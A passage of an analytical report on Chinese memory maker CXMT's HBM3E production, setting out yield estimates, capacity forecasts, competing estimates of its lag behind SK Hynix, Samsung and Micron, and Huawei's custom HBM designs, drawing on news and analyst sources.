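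These yields are inputs to a model, and nobody outside CXMT has measured them. Wang and colleagues suspected that yields on CXMT's 1z-class node were below the 85 to 90% usual for a mature process, partly because the company's profit margins had been low in 2024 and 2025. Still, 25% is consistent with the doubts Zakaria had heard about reaching 40%. Later reports gave similar yields for HBM3E. 이데일리's *"수율 20%도 감수"… 美제재 속 中CXMT, HBM3E 양산 강행* (2026) gave 20% in October, and 장's *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (2026) gave 40% in December.

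### How much HBM CXMT wants to make

SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's HBM capacity to grow twentyfold in three years. The table shows its year-end estimates in wafers per month and the share calculated from them.

| Year | Wafers for HBM | All wafers | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

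The estimate for 2026 is half of the 60,000 wafers in the Korean reports. By 2028 CXMT would have 12% of the world's HBM wafer capacity, but if its combined yield stayed at 25% while its competitors' was 72%, it would produce only about 4% of the stacks.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit its HBM output. In June 2026 ordinary DRAM earned much higher margins than CXMT's HBM and gave more than three times as many bits per wafer, so moving wafers to HBM during a severe memory shortage cost CXMT money. Wang and colleagues assumed that the Chinese government would push the company to make more HBM anyway, because Chinese AI chips need it. CXMT's tiny HBM output is therefore weaker evidence of a technical lag than it looks. Its unstable production and low yields are better evidence, since CXMT would have to fix those whatever volume it chose.

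Wang and colleagues also saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on 8-high and 12-high HBM3E. Customers wanted something more competitive for 2027, when most AI chips would use HBM3E or newer memory. Skipping HBM3 would bring CXMT a generation closer to the leaders, as it did for Micron, but CXMT would be attempting a harder product before the easier one worked. HBM3E may also need better dies. Zakaria considered CXMT's 1z node sufficient only up to HBM3, and Wang and colleagues expected the next node, roughly equivalent to 1a, to be harder to manufacture and slower to ramp up.

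Huawei and CXMT could also develop custom HBM that does not follow JEDEC's standards. Wang and colleagues wrote that the two companies would have such memory and that it would let them close the gap in bandwidth, but gave no speeds or dates. Their claim is plausible because a custom interface could use more connections to make up for slower ones, and Huawei had already planned its own memory types for the Ascend 950 series, according to Tom's Hardware. Custom HBM would fall outside the sequence from HBM3 to HBM4E, so its bandwidth, capacity and power use would have to be compared directly with the leaders'. A custom interface would not improve CXMT's yields, though, and Huawei would still need working stacks in large numbers.

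## HBM3E trial production and the split over the gap, July to December 2026

At the end of July 2026, CXMT's HBM3 was still at the sample stage. On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first to report that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. CXMT seems to have moved to HBM3E without mass-producing HBM3, which SemiAnalysis had thought increasingly likely in June.

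The Information's sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to a same-day Reuters summary by Yim. They said several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors. CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, and the first products using its HBM3E could appear that year if the tests went well.

CXMT, T-Head and Cambricon did not confirm any of this, as The Investor, an English-language Korean business site, pointed out a few days later. CXMT had not disclosed its output, yield or product specifications, or whether any customer had qualified the product. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told the site that CXMT's HBM was "unproven at scale".

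### One generation, two generations, or three to five years

Tom's Hardware called CXMT's small quantities of HBM3E risk production and put the company one generation behind, because the three leaders were already mass-producing HBM4. This compares CXMT's trial production with the leaders' mass production. Samsung and SK Hynix had both sent out HBM4E samples by June, so comparing early stages on both sides puts CXMT two generations behind.

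The Newsway article by 신 also puts CXMT one generation behind, comparing its small-volume HBM3E with HBM4 in mass production. It gives a gap of three to five years in mass-production technology, though the headline gives only three. Newsway was covering a report by The Information, which gave the same range and cited people familiar with CXMT, so the two figures probably share a source. The Information's range isn't tied to a stated milestone. The Investor repeated that range and added that SK Hynix had begun mass-producing HBM3E roughly two years before CXMT started small-volume production.

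Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put Chinese HBM two generations behind the frontier in a 2026 report on Huawei's AI chips, but didn't name the products it was comparing. The gap could be between HBM3 and HBM4 or between HBM3E and HBM4E. The first is more likely, since the report elsewhere treats CXMT as a supplier of "HBM3-class memory or better".

| Estimate | Given by | CXMT's product and stage | Leaders' product and stage |
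|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | Tom's Hardware | HBM3E, risk production | HBM4, mass production |
| One generation | 신 | HBM3E, small volume | HBM4, mass production |
| About two years | The Investor | HBM3E, small volume | HBM3E, mass production at SK Hynix |
| Three to five years | The Information's sources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two generations | Epoch AI | Not stated, probably HBM3 | Not stated, probably HBM4 |

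Most of these estimates can be right at the same time. SK Hynix announced volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, two years and five months before The Information's report. If CXMT reaches volume production only when it expands in 2027, it will be about three to four years behind. If its HBM3E is no better than HBM3, the right comparison is with June 2022, when SK Hynix started producing HBM3, and reaching volume production in mid-2027 would put CXMT five years behind.

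### Yields of 20 to 30 percent, or 40

Reuters published the first yield figures on 28 October in *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Two unnamed people put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT did not respond to Reuters.

Other reports soon gave the same numbers, including *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) and *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차* (고, 2026). Popa credits Reuters. 고's gap of up to 50 percentage points with SK Hynix equals the difference between 70% and 20%. All this coverage should count as one piece of evidence.

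A company would normally wait for better yields before starting production. But Reuters' sources said Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory and were buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. CXMT can therefore sell stacks that cost more to make than anyone else's. Its start of production is better evidence of demand than of skill, and a lag measured from start dates will understate how far it trails.

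In early December, two banks published yield estimates for CXMT that seem to conflict. On 3 December, Nomura estimated about 25% after final testing. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley wrote that its checks showed CXMT entering mass production of HBM3E in November with a yield of about 40%, according to 林 (2026), *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*. CXMT's target was 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

The banks may have measured different things. Suppose Morgan Stanley's 40% is the share of good dies on a wafer. With the 70% assembly yield that SemiAnalysis used in its model, the share of working stacks would be

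0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28,

or 28%, close to Nomura's figure and inside Reuters' range. But Morgan Stanley compared its 40% with the leaders' 70% and with earlier expectations of 20% to 30%, which suggests that it meant finished stacks. The yield could also have improved. Reuters reported that CXMT had sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, the second with changes meant to raise the yield. The difference matters, because a wafer gives 60% more working stacks at 40% than at 25%.

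The Chinese technology site 快科技 (Kuaikeji) defended CXMT's 40% yield. According to its article *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), reports from 2024 put Samsung's and SK Hynix's first HBM3E yields at 10% to 20%. Morgan Stanley also thought the two had started lower than CXMT. Neither company publishes its HBM3E yield, as 장 noted, so these figures are hard to check. If they're true, CXMT's low yield is partly normal for the first months of production, and it is fairer to compare it with the leaders' yields in 2024.

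The mass production that Morgan Stanley said began in November was probably the limited production that Reuters' source had predicted. CXMT's 17.1-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai for stacking and packaging HBM had been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year, so it could hardly have handled large volumes in November. This also fits Downing's statement late that month that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume.

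If the November date is correct, CXMT reached mass production of HBM3E two years and eight months after SK Hynix. 快科技 put the gap at about two years.

### HBM3E with the speed of HBM3

One of Reuters' sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. That makes it hard to measure the gap in generations, because speed is the main difference between the two products. HBM3 runs each of its 1,024 data connections at 6.4 gigabits per second and HBM3E at up to 9.6, according to the usual specification that Tom's Hardware quotes. If "performance" meant bandwidth, CXMT's stacks ran below the midpoint of 8 gigabits per second per connection, or 1,024 gigabytes per second for the whole stack.

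HBM3E's second advantage is capacity. With 24-gigabit dies, an 8-high stack holds 24 GB and a 12-high stack 36 GB. A CXMT stack with such dies could match HBM3E's capacity even if it fell short of its speed. Customers also don't always run HBM3E at its maximum of 9.6 gigabits per second. Nvidia's B300, by Epoch AI's figures, gets 8 TB/s from eight stacks, or 1 TB/s from each.

CXMT's product can still be called HBM3E, since the company designed it as HBM3E and nobody has published a minimum speed that it fails to meet. But a stack with the bandwidth of HBM3 should count as HBM3 when measuring the lag, because chip designers buy HBM for its bandwidth. CXMT would then be two generations behind HBM4 instead of one, which agrees with Epoch AI. In November 2026 it would have been almost four and a half years behind SK Hynix. This conclusion depends on one anonymous person's account of tests on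 early samples, and CXMT may raise the speed before it expands production.

### A 73-fold gap in volume

A date for CXMT's HBM3E, even an accurate one, doesn't show how much the company can make. Counterpoint figures quoted by Reuters put SK Hynix at 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so CXMT's share was close to zero.

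Epoch AI estimated how much usable HBM two buyers, Nvidia and Huawei, could have. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia could have 73 times as much in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. "Usable" means what remains after losses in making the dies, stacking them and building the stacks into finished chips. The comparison leaves out HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the export controls or obtained through smuggling.

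Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM wafers as year-end rates and allowed five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT's HBM production was much smaller than it would be by December 2026. Together, these two assumptions cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Both are sensible, but without them the gap with Nvidia would be only about 18-fold, assuming the estimate for Nvidia stayed the same.

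Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's output in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for supply. It also assumed that XMC, the smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In the model, Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.

These shares turn the comparison between customers into a rough comparison between suppliers. In 2026 Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, plus an amount from XMC equal to another 10% of CXMT's output, for a total of 85%. Nvidia gets 73 times that total, or 62 times CXMT's output. Since Nvidia's supply is 52% of the world's, the world makes about 119 times as much usable HBM as CXMT, which puts CXMT's share a little under 1%. The same calculation for 2028 gives about 5%. Both estimates are approximate because Huawei and Nvidia may lose different amounts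 when they build stacks into chips.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 seems to overstate CXMT's output. It has CXMT and XMC supplying almost a million stacks of HBM, enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, the version of its newest AI processor that needs HBM, at four stacks per chip. But CXMT was still sampling HBM3 in July and apparently didn't start regular production of HBM3E until November. With a five-month delay, wafers started in November would end up in finished chips around April 2027. Unless CXMT was already supplying Huawei with something else, the 2026 gap was probably well above 73-fold.

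The 11-fold gap in 2028 is a forecast that assumes CXMT will expand as fast as SemiAnalysis expects and improve its yield. The figure also compares gigabytes without adjusting for their speed. If the gap is measured by the total memory bandwidth of the chips each company ships, Epoch AI expects it to narrow much less, from 71-fold in 2026 to 32-fold in 2028, because Nvidia will be moving to faster HBM.

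Morgan Stanley expected China to have enough domestic HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI accelerators. More than 80% of the AI chips shipped in China would have no domestic HBM, which implies total shipments of more than four million chips. On either estimate, CXMT's product could be only three years behind and the company could still be unable to supply most of its home market.

### Huawei's memory and its unnamed maker

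Huawei sells AI chips with own-brand memory, and nobody has publicly identified the memory's maker. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) recounts that the company announced two types for the Ascend 950 series in September 2025. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper type, meant for recommendation systems and for processing a language model's prompt. HiZQ 2.0 is meant for training and text generation, and provides 144 GB of capacity and 4 TB/s of bandwidth.

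Epoch AI doubts that the cheaper memory is HBM. The chip that uses it, the 950PR, has a total bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s, and in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, and that CXMT may supply it. If so, CXMT could be Huawei's largest memory supplier without having made any progress in HBM.

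HiZQ 2.0 is harder to identify. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT has four stacks, so each delivers about 1 TB/s, which is more than ordinary HBM3 but less than the full speed of HBM3E. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version, which Epoch AI thinks uses 8-high stacks of 24 GB each, the standard capacity for an 8-high HBM3E stack. These specifications match what Reuters' sources said about CXMT's HBM3E fairly well, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT can already make 8-high stacks. HiZQ 2.0 could be CXMT's HBM3E under Huawei's name, but it could also be smuggled foreign HBM3E or a product from XMC. 快科技 thought that Huawei's custom HBM and CXMT's HBM3E were separate products, and that CXMT was probably following the standard design so that it could sell to other customers.

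If CXMT makes HiZQ 2.0, it might have reached regular production before November, and sales of the 950DT would be the best available measure of its HBM output. If XMC or smugglers supply the stacks, those sales are not evidence of CXMT's production.

Huawei will present a newer design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design. The paper's title describes a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, built-in memory controllers and five layers of bonded wafers. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that it had twice the "data-pin density" of the Korean makers' current chips. The title gives the number of connections, which is twice HBM4's 2,048, but not their density or speed. With that many connections, each would need to run at only 4 gigabits per second, slower than in HBM3, to reach the HBM4 standard's 2 TB/s.

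*华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026) explains that ISSCC accepts only designs that their makers have built and measured. A working chip can still be far from mass production. The five layers use hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper. An August article on SK Hynix's website expected this technique to reach large-scale use in HBM only with HBM4E or HBM5. Huawei is also bonding whole wafers, so it can't discard bad dies before stacking. If four of the layers are DRAM, which Huawei hasn't disclosed, and 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only 41% of the stacks would have four good dies. With the 35% yield that SemiAnalysis assumed for CXMT's HBM3 dies, the figure would be 1.5%, before any repairs.

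王 found no clear link between this design and the memory in the Ascend chips, and there is no public evidence that CXMT makes either. CXMT will present its own work on DDR5 and LPDDR6 at the same conference, where Samsung will present a 48 GB HBM4E.
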